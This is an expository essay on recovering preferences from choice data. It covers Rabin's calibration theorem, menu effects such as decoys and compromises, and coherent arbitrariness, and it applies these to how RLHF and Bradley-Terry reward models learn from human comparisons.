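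Recovering a preference also doesn't by itself recover the numbers in a utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) note in *Recovering Utility* that estimated utility functions can converge to the wrong function even when the estimated preferences converge to the right one. They show that, for choices under uncertainty with money payoffs, assuming that more money is better solves this problem for many standard models. A planner who only wants the best available option can use the ranking alone.

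### Exact answers from finite data

The recovery theorems describe a limit, but finitely many choices can prove some preferences with certainty. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, show this for pairwise comparisons with a short argument. Suppose a person prefers bundle A to bundle B, their preferences are continuous, and the compared pairs eventually come close to every possible pair. At some point the person will choose a bundle slightly smaller than A over one slightly larger than B. If more is better, this one choice proves that they prefer A to B.

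To prove in this way that someone prefers (900, 100) to (100, 900), the economist needs a record of them rejecting a bundle at least as large as (100, 900), and local data contain no such record. Even in a chain of comparisons, the last bundle rejected must be that large.

For purchases, Kübler and colleagues need stronger assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, monotone (more is better), strictly convex (a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either) and Lipschitzian, which limits how unevenly indifference curves can be spaced. The observed prices must come close to every combination of positive prices. Since the model fixes income at 1, this includes prices so low that the person could buy enormous bundles. Under these assumptions, a finite number of purchases is enough to infer any given strict preference, and to predict what the person would buy at any given prices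 to any desired accuracy.

That number isn't known in advance, and whatever it is, some pairs of bundles remain undecided. The theorem also fails without the Lipschitz assumption, and no finite record can test whether that assumption holds. *Preference Identification* cites an example by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in which two different preferences lead to exactly the same purchases. Pairwise comparisons are more informative than purchases in this respect, because they would tell the two preferences apart.

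In a later version, Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) treat local data explicitly, showing that if the observed purchases fill an open region of bundles and preferences are smooth, the record identifies preferences within that region. They say their results don't apply directly to empirical work, but are worth having because estimation without a formula is futile if identification fails even in principle. They also cite Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra, who showed in 2006 that demand is learnable from examples if it satisfies a Lipschitz condition. "Learnable" here means that predictions will probably be good for most new budgets drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a budget a hundred times larger.

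Local data can fail to identify individual preferences even within the region they cover if the economist sees only total demand. Suppose two people each maximize xy, while in a second pair one person maximizes (x + 1)y and the other (x − 1)y. At prices (1, 1) and an income of 10 each, the first two both buy (5, 5), while the second two buy (4.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 4.5). Each pair buys (10, 10) in total, and their totals match at other prices and incomes too, unless someone cannot afford one unit of x. Kübler and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that local data on total demand can leave individual preferences unidentified. Observing incomes down to zero would be enough to identify those preferences.

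### What a formula adds

In practice, economists usually assume a formula for utility, which can make predictions about distant choices very precise. A linear utility function, αx + βy, has only one unknown that matters, the ratio of α to β, so a single comparison between equally good bundles would determine every choice. But the two purchases in the example are inconsistent with this formula. Under it, a person would buy some of both goods at prices (1, 2) only if the second good were worth exactly twice as much to them as the first, and at prices (2, 1) only if the first were worth exactly twice as much as the second.

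An additive formula, f(x) + g(y), does fit the two purchases. Suppose the value of one more unit of each good falls as a power of the amount the person already has. If the power is the same for both goods, it must be about 0.63, and the formula predicts an even split at prices (1, 1), with 4 units of the first good at an income of 8 and 500 at an income of 1,000. If the powers may differ, the purchases determine only their sum, about 1.26. Powers of 0.50 for the first good and 0.76 for the second fit equally well. They predict 4.1 units of the first good at an income of 8, but about 870 at an income of 1,000.

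The prediction of exactly 500 therefore comes almost entirely from assuming equal powers. A good fit to the purchases is no evidence for that assumption, since unequal powers fit them perfectly too. The assumption might still be right. Data showing equal powers in many other people, at many levels of income, would give an economist some reason to use it here.

Expected utility is a more favourable case, in which a person ranks lotteries by the average utility of their prizes. Chambers and colleagues show that comparisons within a small region of lotteries are then enough to recover the ranking of all lotteries over the same prizes. The region can be any closed, convex set with a non-empty interior, as long as the comparisons are dense within it.

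Suppose the prizes are a mug, a bicycle and a car, and every lottery in the data gives each prize a probability close to one third. The person's choices show that they are indifferent to trading 3 percentage points of their chance of the bicycle for 2 points more chance of the mug and 1 point more chance of the car. If the mug has a utility of 0 and the car a utility of 1, the bicycle's utility must be 1/3. The person would therefore give up a guaranteed bicycle for a coin flip between the car and the mug, although no lottery in the data gave any prize a probability near 1.

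This inference relies on the independence axiom, which implies that a given shift in probabilities is worth the same no matter which lottery the person starts from. The economist can test the axiom on lotteries that give each of the three prizes a probability close to one third, but would not learn from this whether the person places a special value on certainty. The comparisons must also include every prize, because the utility of an omitted prize could be any number.

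## A refused small bet and the large bets it seems to imply

Economists also use expected utility to reason from small sums of money to much larger ones, and in 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that this can give absurd results. Suppose a person cares only about their total wealth, and their utility is concave, so each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. If they would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

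Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if the gain were a billion dollars. The model determines the choice about the second bet, which a record of purchases alone would not, but almost nobody would accept its answer.

### From $11 to any sum

The argument is easier to follow with a bet that loses $10 or gains $11. If a person with wealth w refuses it, then

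u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10)

The next 11 dollars are worth no more in total than the last 10. On average, then, a dollar just above the person's current wealth is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar just below it. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, turn this into a short proof by dividing wealth into blocks of $11:

1. Because utility is concave, the last 10 dollars are worth at most 10/11 of the last 11. The next block is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the last block.
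2. The person would still refuse the bet if they were $11 or $22 richer, so the value of a block keeps shrinking by the same factor. If the next block is worth 1, the blocks from there upwards are worth at most 1, 10/11, (10/11)² and so on. However many blocks the person gains, these values add up to less than 11.
3. Going down, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. Losing k blocks therefore costs at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ᵏ, which equals 11 × (1.1ᵏ − 1). For k = 8, this is 12.6.

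A loss of $88 therefore outweighs any possible gain. In the $100 and $110 bet, every sum is ten times larger, so a loss of $880 outweighs any possible gain, and so does a loss of $1,000.

The absurd conclusion about large bets depends on the person refusing the same small bet at one wealth level after another. This premise is much stronger than it sounds. It implies that the value of an extra $11 halves about every $80, so someone who became $1,100 richer would value another $11 at less than 1/13,000 of what it is worth to them now. A single refusal at one level of wealth does not imply this, and is compatible with accepting an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200.

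Given that premise, even a slight reluctance is enough. Balter and colleagues calculated which gains a person must turn down if they refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining a little more:

| Possible loss | Refuses to gain $101 | Refuses to gain $105 | Refuses to gain $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | up to $415 | up to $483 | up to $601 |
| $800 | up to $866 | up to $1,280 | up to $6,716 |
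| $1,000 | up to $1,107 | up to $1,918 | any gain |
| $2,000 | up to $2,491 | any gain | any gain |
| $8,000 | any gain | any gain | any gain |

Bengt Hansson noticed the effect before Rabin. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, recount his 1988 example of a person who, at every wealth level, only just prefers a sure $1 to an even chance of $3 or nothing. This person could also prefer a sure $1 to a one-in-four chance of $1 million.

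### When the refusals stop at $350,000

Nobody can observe a person's choices at every level of wealth, so Rabin also gave a version that assumes the refusal only below a certain level. Suppose we know only that a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000. At a wealth of $340,000, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

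Above the ceiling, the argument relies only on concavity, which means that a dollar there is worth no more than the last dollars below it. The $10,000 between the person's wealth of $340,000 and the ceiling contains 95 blocks of $105, each worth at most 100/105 of the one before. A dollar at the ceiling is therefore worth at most about a hundredth of what it is worth at $340,000.

Balter and colleagues raised the refused gain from $635,670 to $1,015,102, partly by measuring losses in smaller steps than Rabin had. Their calculation sets the wealth ceiling at $300,000 and the person's wealth at $290,000, but the result depends only on the $10,000 difference. The same small refusals therefore imply refusing an even larger gain, which makes the original problem worse.

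### Gains and losses instead of total wealth

Each small refusal seems reasonable. The absurdity comes from treating refusals at different wealth levels as evidence about overlapping parts of a single utility curve, as we must if utility depends on total wealth. People may instead count gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, which moves as they get richer.

Rabin attributed such refusals to loss aversion, meaning that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Suppose a person counts every lost dollar twice. However rich they are, they refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, because the loss counts as $20. But they would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,001, so the same small refusals now imply ordinary behaviour with large stakes.

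There is another reason to doubt that people who refuse small bets are thinking about their total wealth. Most people's wealth is already uncertain because of investments, jobs and health. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) shows that this uncertainty makes it hard to explain why people would refuse many small favourable bets under any theory in which they prefer more money to less.

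The bet can help the person reach a given target, such as $50,000, only if they would otherwise end up within $11 below it, and it can hurt only if they would otherwise end up within $10 above it. If their wealth is uncertain enough, it is more likely to fall in the $11 range than in the $10 range, so accepting the bet raises their chance of reaching the target. When this holds for every possible target, accepting gives a better distribution of possible wealth, however cautious the person is. For two common bell-shaped distributions, the Laplace and the logistic, a standard deviation of $200 is enough. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 in a single day.

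In a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of clients at a US bank turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. Their median wealth was over $10 million. They probably judged the bet on its own, which economists call narrow framing. If they had combined it with the rest of their finances, many of them would have been choosing a lower chance of reaching any given level of wealth. A planner who fits a utility function over total wealth to these refusals is therefore using choices in which the clients probably didn't consider their total wealth.

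### Does this refute expected utility?

In 2001 Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler declared expected utility theory "an ex-hypothesis". Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, reply that Rabin's theorem applies to only one version of the theory. The axioms of expected utility concern preferences among lotteries over prizes and don't specify what the prizes are. They can be levels of total wealth or, as in most theories of bidding at auctions, amounts of income.

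Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a concave function in which the utility of an income y is 0.9y + 0.1 when y is below $1, and y^0.9 otherwise. A person who maximizes it refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, and would accept the risk only for a gain of about $149 or more. But the same person accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412. If utility depends on total wealth instead, Cox and Sadiraj's derivation implies that someone who always refuses the small bet would refuse an even chance of losing $1,680, however large the possible gain.

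They also propose a function that treats initial wealth and income separately. A person's caution can then depend on how rich they are, but the function doesn't add wealth and income together, so it also avoids Rabin's conclusion.

The economist Peter Wakker defends Rabin. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020), which Wakker co-wrote, treats "utility of income" as another term for reference dependence. On its definition, the theory remains expected utility only if the reference point is fixed. The reference point of Cox and Sadiraj's person moves, because that person starts counting from zero again whenever their wealth changes.

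This dispute is partly about what to call expected utility, but the answer matters to a planner. Suppose Cox and Sadiraj's person receives $1,000, comes to regard it as part of their wealth, and is then offered an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. They refuse. If they instead choose between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $900 or $1,110, then under the same utility function they take the chance. Because the final sums are the same in both cases, these choices don't rank levels of wealth, and a planner still lacks a single function of wealth to maximize. Cox and Sadiraj are right that the theorem doesn't refute the axioms, but Rabin and Wakker seem right about the model most people would use to plan someone's finances.

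Cox and Sadiraj also argue that loss aversion doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that, for every sum x above $100, a person prefers x for sure to an even chance of x − $100 or x + $110. Suppose also that they think of all these sums as income, so none of the outcomes is a loss and loss aversion has no effect. Every version of expected utility that Cox and Sadiraj discuss then implies that the person prefers $6,000 for sure to an even chance of $4,000 or some larger sum, however large. Prospect theory, the best-known theory with loss aversion, gives the same result for a slightly more favourable bet.

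In 2006 Cox and Sadiraj left open whether people have such preferences. As Bleichrodt and colleagues recount, they and two co-authors later tested 41 German students in an experiment published in 2013. For six sums between €3,000 and €110,000, most students preferred keeping the sum to a bet that would reduce it by €100 or increase it by €110. They had only a small chance of playing for these sums, through an arrangement with a casino. If the result holds for the sums in between, it is also a problem for a concave utility of income. It could still fit a theory in which people give a 50% chance of the better outcome less than half the weight.

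### Testing the explanations

Bleichrodt and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the possible causes. The participants were 77 students in Rotterdam, most of them studying finance. Each received €10 for taking part, and two randomly selected students in each of the four sessions played one of their choices for real money. 88% of the students refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11.

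The researchers first tested whether the students were underweighting the chance of winning. They measured how likely the better outcome had to be to carry half the weight in each student's decisions, and the average was 63%. They then offered each student the same €10 and €11 bet, with that student's measured probability as the chance of winning, and 74% of the students still refused.

Under prospect theory, people may also weigh the chances of gains and losses differently, so the researchers measured the chance of winning at which each student weighed the chances of winning and losing equally. This averaged 52%, and 87% of the students refused the bet at their own figure. The measured utility of these small amounts was nearly linear, so curvature didn't explain the refusals either. Losses counted about twice as much as gains.

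The last test presented the same final sums in two ways. In one, students received a payment and then chose between keeping it and taking a bet that would lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, most of the payment was included in the outcomes, and students chose between €10 for sure and a bet that would pay €21 or nothing. Both bets again used each student's own figure for the chance of the better outcome. The share of students who chose the safe option was 78% in the first case and 62% in the second.

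Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence explains the paradox and that the other causes contribute nothing. The final test supports a role for reference dependence, because only the description changed. But the difference was only about 12 students (p = 0.04), and a majority still chose safety when they faced no losses. The researchers attribute that caution to underweighting the chances of gains. An earlier paper, Cox and Sadiraj's *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001), cites another experiment without losses, in which 81% of 175 people chose more cautiously than someone who maximizes expected money would. Loss aversion can explain much of the refusal of Rabin's bet, but people are cautious with small sums for other reasons too.

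### Do people keep refusing as they get richer?

The theorem requires one person to refuse the small bet at many levels of wealth. Experimenters usually observe many people, each at one level, and infer that a person who became richer would behave like those who are already richer. Bleichrodt and colleagues find this inference plausible.

Harrison and colleagues tested Rabin's premise more directly by varying the money each participant had in the laboratory. They gave 590 students at an American university 28 choices between a safe sum and a risky option with a slightly higher average payoff. The safe sum was between $15 and $30 in half the choices and between $120 and $135 in the others, while the possible gains and losses around it stayed similar. According to their preferred statistical model, students chose the safe sum 68% of the time when it was $15 but 33% when it was $135. The researchers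 conclude that the premise is false for students like these.

This result weakens the premise, but the model remains implausible. If these students were maximizing a utility of total wealth, the curve would have to bend sharply at whatever wealth they arrived with and straighten out about $100 above it. They more likely compared a possible loss of $10 with the $15 or $135 in front of them. The German students' refusals at much larger sums support the premise, though Harrison and colleagues object that participants may have regarded those sums as hypothetical.

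### Noisy choices and larger stakes

Rabin's theorem assumes that people choose without error. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, found a related problem in models that turn a difference in utility into a probability of choice, as the Bradley-Terry model does. They describe two people, Anne and Bob, whose choices fit a standard formula for utility. Anne has the more sharply curved utility function and makes fewer errors. Given a choice between $8 for sure and an even chance of $4 or $12, she takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When every amount triples, the same fitted models predict 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob.

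The order reverses because Anne's utility function flattens faster. Tripling the sums multiplies the utility difference between the two options by about 1.25 for her and about 2.16 for Bob. Her errors stay the same size, so her predicted choices remain closer to a coin flip. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, for two of the formulas economists use most, some reversals remain even if the errors differ between people in any way or vary smoothly with the options. An economist who fits either formula to small bets and uses it to decide who should hold the safer investments could give them to the wrong person.

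## Choices that change with the menu or the wording

In the last of Bleichrodt and colleagues' tests, some students' choices changed when only the description of the money changed. Choices can also change with the other options on offer. This is a basic problem for a planner who relies on pairwise comparisons, because each comparison is a choice from a menu of two options, but the planner then maximizes over a menu of thousands or millions. If people rank A and B differently depending on what else is available, their ranking of the pair alone may not hold in the larger menu.

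Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that this never happens: adding a third option does not change the relative preference between the first two. For choices that involve chance, the psychologist Duncan Luce gave the assumption an exact form in 1959. The probability of choosing A, divided by the probability of choosing B, must be the same in every menu that contains both. The logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger menus, has this property built in:

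P(A chosen from a menu) = e^(r(A)) / (the sum of e^r over all options on the menu)

Dividing the probability for A by the probability for B leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is on the menu.

### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. Under IIA, the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders must stay at one to one. Red and blue buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters. The model therefore predicts that repainting the buses will make a sixth of the commuters stop driving. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the bus riders would split evenly between the two colours, giving shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

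The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, using recordings of classical music. The buses came later.

Every commuter in this town can have a stable utility function. IIA then fails only for the town as a whole, because its commuters have different tastes and the model represents them as copies of one noisy person. A group of people with stable preferences still satisfies a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Anyone who picks the car from a large menu prefers it to everything else on that menu, so they would also pick it from any smaller menu that includes it. If a new option does raise the share of an old one, different tastes can't explain it, and some people must have changed their ranking because of the menu.

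### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found such violations by giving 153 business students choices among products described by two numbers. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the target but is worse, so there is no reason to buy it. The competitor costs more than the decoy, so only the target is at least as good as the decoy on every count. Students chose decoys about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across six types of product. The share rose in 18 of 24 cases, including one car whose share rose from 44% to 66%. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect.

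Decoys worked best when they extended the range of the attribute on which the target was weak, as the beer decoy does. Such decoys raised the target's share by 13 points. This may be because the competitor's lead of 20 quality points looks smaller on a menu that runs from 40 to 70 than on one that runs from 50 to 70. Students may also have assumed at first that every beer on the list was popular with someone.

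The effect was much weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. They switched between target and competitor in 109 of 552 choices. In 69 of these cases they had chosen the target with the decoy present, and in the other 40 they had chosen the competitor. Most of the switches therefore cancelled out, as ordinary noise would. The target's share was only 3 points higher with the decoy, 56% against 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

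An option can also be chosen more often because it lies in the middle of a menu. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this compromise effect on 372 students. The neatest case involved calculator batteries that differed in expected life and probability of corrosion. Students read about three batteries, one of which was unavailable. The unavailable battery varied, while the two they could choose between stayed the same.

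| Unavailable battery | Chose 12 hours, 2% corrosion | Chose 14 hours, 4% corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 0% corrosion | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% corrosion | 40% | 60% |

A battery that nobody could choose changed which option the majority preferred. Across 11 options in five types of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was the compromise, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

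Simonson suggests that people who are unsure of their own preferences choose whatever they can most easily justify. Students who expected to defend their choices in front of the class showed a stronger attraction effect than the others, which fits this explanation, but their compromise effect was hardly any stronger.

### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

By 2014 the attraction effect was one of the best-known findings in consumer research. That year, Frederick, Lee and Baskin's *The Limits of Attraction* reported 19 studies in which people tasted, saw or otherwise experienced at least one feature of the options instead of reading a number for it. None of the studies showed the effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The 1982 results would suggest an increase, though chance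 could explain the drop (p = 0.06).

The researchers then changed only how they presented the options. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the riskier gamble. In another, 240 people chose between televisions that differed in price and picture quality.

| Share choosing the target | Without decoy | With decoy |
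|---|---|---|
| Gamble, chances as numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Gamble, chances as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Television, picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Television, picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

A repeat of the television study with 4,033 people again found an attraction effect with numbers but not with photographs. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which clearly succeeded. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect smaller.

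Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy has little influence on people who already clearly prefer the target or the competitor (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). It should matter more when preferences are weak, for example because the products are unfamiliar. Simonson also replied, calling the replications misguided in the title of his paper.

The point about weak preferences is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain the television results. With photographs and no decoy, people split 53 to 47, so the group had no clear favourite. But individuals could still have had firm preferences, with about half favouring each option.

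Reading two chatbot answers is more like tasting drinks than like reading a table of prices and ratings, so decoys probably matter less in RLHF data than the 1982 results suggest. But if Huber, Payne and Puto are right, the menu will still affect choices on questions where people have no settled view.

### When it is reasonable to let the menu matter

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that people's choices can depend on the menu without their making a mistake. Suppose a polite guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. The guest takes nothing, so as not to deprive someone else, but would take an apple if there were two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing. Good manners fully explain this reversal, even though it violates IIA.

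A planner who had only the pairwise comparison would conclude that the guest dislikes apples, and would withhold them even when there were hundreds. The comparison is accurate and the guest is consistent, but the planner wrongly assumes that a choice between two options doesn't depend on the number of options.

A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but not if the acquaintance offered you a choice between tea and cocaine. The extra option changes what you know about the host. Something similar may explain part of the compromise effect, since a shopper who wants an average product can learn from the shelf what "average" is. Huber and colleagues repeat an older example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish makes the one that used to be the most expensive acceptable.

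Sen's remedy is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one apple of several" are different acts, and a single utility function can rank both. But if every change to the menu turns the options into new ones, then any set of choices is consistent, and a choice from one menu is no evidence about choices from another. The planner has to decide which features of a menu matter (the number of apples left, but not the colour of the basket), and can't do so from the comparisons alone.

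### Orderly comparisons at an accidental level

In the experiments described so far, the menu affected which option people preferred. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that people can rank options sensibly even when the values they put on them are nearly accidental. They called this "coherent arbitrariness".

They showed 55 MBA students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that could commit them to a real purchase. These are the average bids for two of the products:

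| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| 00 to 19 | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| 80 to 99 | $26.18 | $55.64 |

Both groups valued the keyboard about twice as much as the trackball, and more than 95% of the students put the keyboard first. But the students with the highest numbers bid about three times as much as those with the lowest. In another experiment, students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a price of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

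Suppose a keyboard costs $40 to make. A planner who took these bids at face value would make keyboards for the students with high numbers and not for those with low numbers. Asking the students to compare the products would not reveal the problem, because both groups rank them the same way. The consistency tests that economists apply to purchases would not reveal it either, if each person stuck to the level that the first number had suggested.

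Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed overall level either. This matters when the planner must weigh the options against something outside the comparisons, such as money, a user's time or a risk of injury.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had at most weak effects on valuations of ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller, statistically insignificant difference. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) found no effect in a large sample when people valuing a bottle of wine could see that the first price was random. A threefold difference is therefore probably not typical. But the argument about rankings doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because comparisons among the products would miss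 any shift in their common level.

### Concise and informative answers

RLHF inherits the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) assumption from the model it fits. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead RLHF to train a chatbot to give the answers that fewer people want.

Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer long, informative ones, and nobody cares which of two concise answers they get. People see two concise answers and one long one, and pick their favourite. Those who prefer concise answers split evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The logit model can match these shares only by scoring the long answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each concise one. Optimization then pushes the chatbot towards long answers, even though most people prefer concise ones. If people see just one answer of each type, the shares are 60%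 and 40%, and the concise answer correctly scores about 0.41 higher.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version for people who fall into two such camps. Their result depends on a threshold, which is the average share of places that the majority's preferred type of answer fills on menus containing both types. If the majority is smaller than this threshold, then with enough data the trained model almost never gives that type of answer. For pairs, the threshold is 50%, so any majority is large enough. But if the reference policy writes the majority's type 80% of the time and people choose among four answers, the threshold is about 66%, and a 60% majority loses. The method fails in this case because the reference policy already wrote mostly the type of answer that most people prefer.

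The researchers also tested this with real reward models, using one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The AI model GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, preferring the informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, but one trained on menus of one concise and three informative answers picked it less than half the time. As before, three informative answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single concise one. The result matches the theory's prediction, though the test was narrow because it used only one question and simulated judges.

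The methods differ in how much this harms them:

- Standard RLHF, with a separate reward model, goes wrong in this way only when people choose from three or more answers. So does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.
- Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) can fail even with pairs, because they use the language model's own probability of writing an answer as its score. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the concise answer and 100 ways to word the long one. To match a 60–40 preference, inclusive learning makes each concise version 1.5 times as likely as each long one. But there are ten times as many long versions, so the model gives a long answer 87% of the time.

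Most RLHF uses pairs, which limits the problem. But larger menus are common in some products, such as when a customer-service worker picks one of several suggested replies. Xu and colleagues mention that developers could convert such choices into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. One flaw appears in the menus of one concise and three informative answers. If the chosen answer counts as beating the other three, each person who likes concise answers contributes three wins for the concise answer, while each person who likes informative ones contributes only one win against it. The concise answer then wins 56% of its comparisons, although 70% of people prefer the other type. The problem disappears if people rank all four answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, because everyone then contributes three comparisons between the two types.

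Adding a third option can also reverse a model's choice between the first two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained with RLHF on two options almost always chose the one that the majority preferred. When a third was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The paper also tests an alternative method, a maximal lottery, which is a way of randomizing among the options that no rival would beat in a majority vote. This method chose the majority's favourite in both cases. Near-duplicate answers in the training data cause a related problem.

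### Ratings that change with the wording

In the calculations about concise and informative answers, each person was assumed to have a fixed preference. Psychologists have long doubted that people do. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one they already have. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

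Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the feedback used in RLHF has this weakness. They analysed people's scores for chatbot answers in PRISM and ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, so they are only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons.

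In PRISM, some people scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One person scored a greeting and the chatbot's polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which such scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

The paper reports finding three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that make the same request in different words. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The paper also gives a higher figure for inconsistency in PluriHarms, 36%, but this counts four pairs of prompts that differ in substance, which people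 ought to score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If developers removed the less consistent half, the overall average would therefore rise by about 6.6 points, half the shift of about 13 points that the paper reports. The paper also reports that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

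To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding these together, so 11% is a better estimate of how often filtering changes the verdict.

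Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately selected borderline prompts, on which a small shift can change a majority. Their measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts within a theme differ greatly in severity. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can look inconsistent, while one who rates them all as very harmful looks consistent. This could partly explain the finding that consistent raters are stricter.

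The repeated and reworded items are better evidence because the same person gave different scores to the same thing, or nearly the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements in RLHF are probably sound, especially when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They are more concerned about contested questions, such as whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. One person gave the same neutral answer to that question 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Averaging many such scores would produce a stable number, but a different mix of wordings and occasions could produce a different one.

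## How the answers picked for comparison decide the learned ranking

Even if every labeler has a firm ranking and reports it honestly, the learned ranking can depend on which answers the developers show them. Suppose three-fifths of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two-fifths rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, the answers win at these rates:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
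|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

Standard reward learning ranks B first. If the developers leave C out of the comparisons, A comes first, by 60% to 40%. The labelers' preferences are the same in both cases, unlike those of the shoppers, which changed with the options offered.

### Borda count

The totals in the table are a form of Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average rate at which it beats the answers in the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count when labelers differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't capture.

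During fitting, each win raises an answer's score and each loss lowers it, and surprising results change it more. These changes cancel out only when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same pool, the scores must end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

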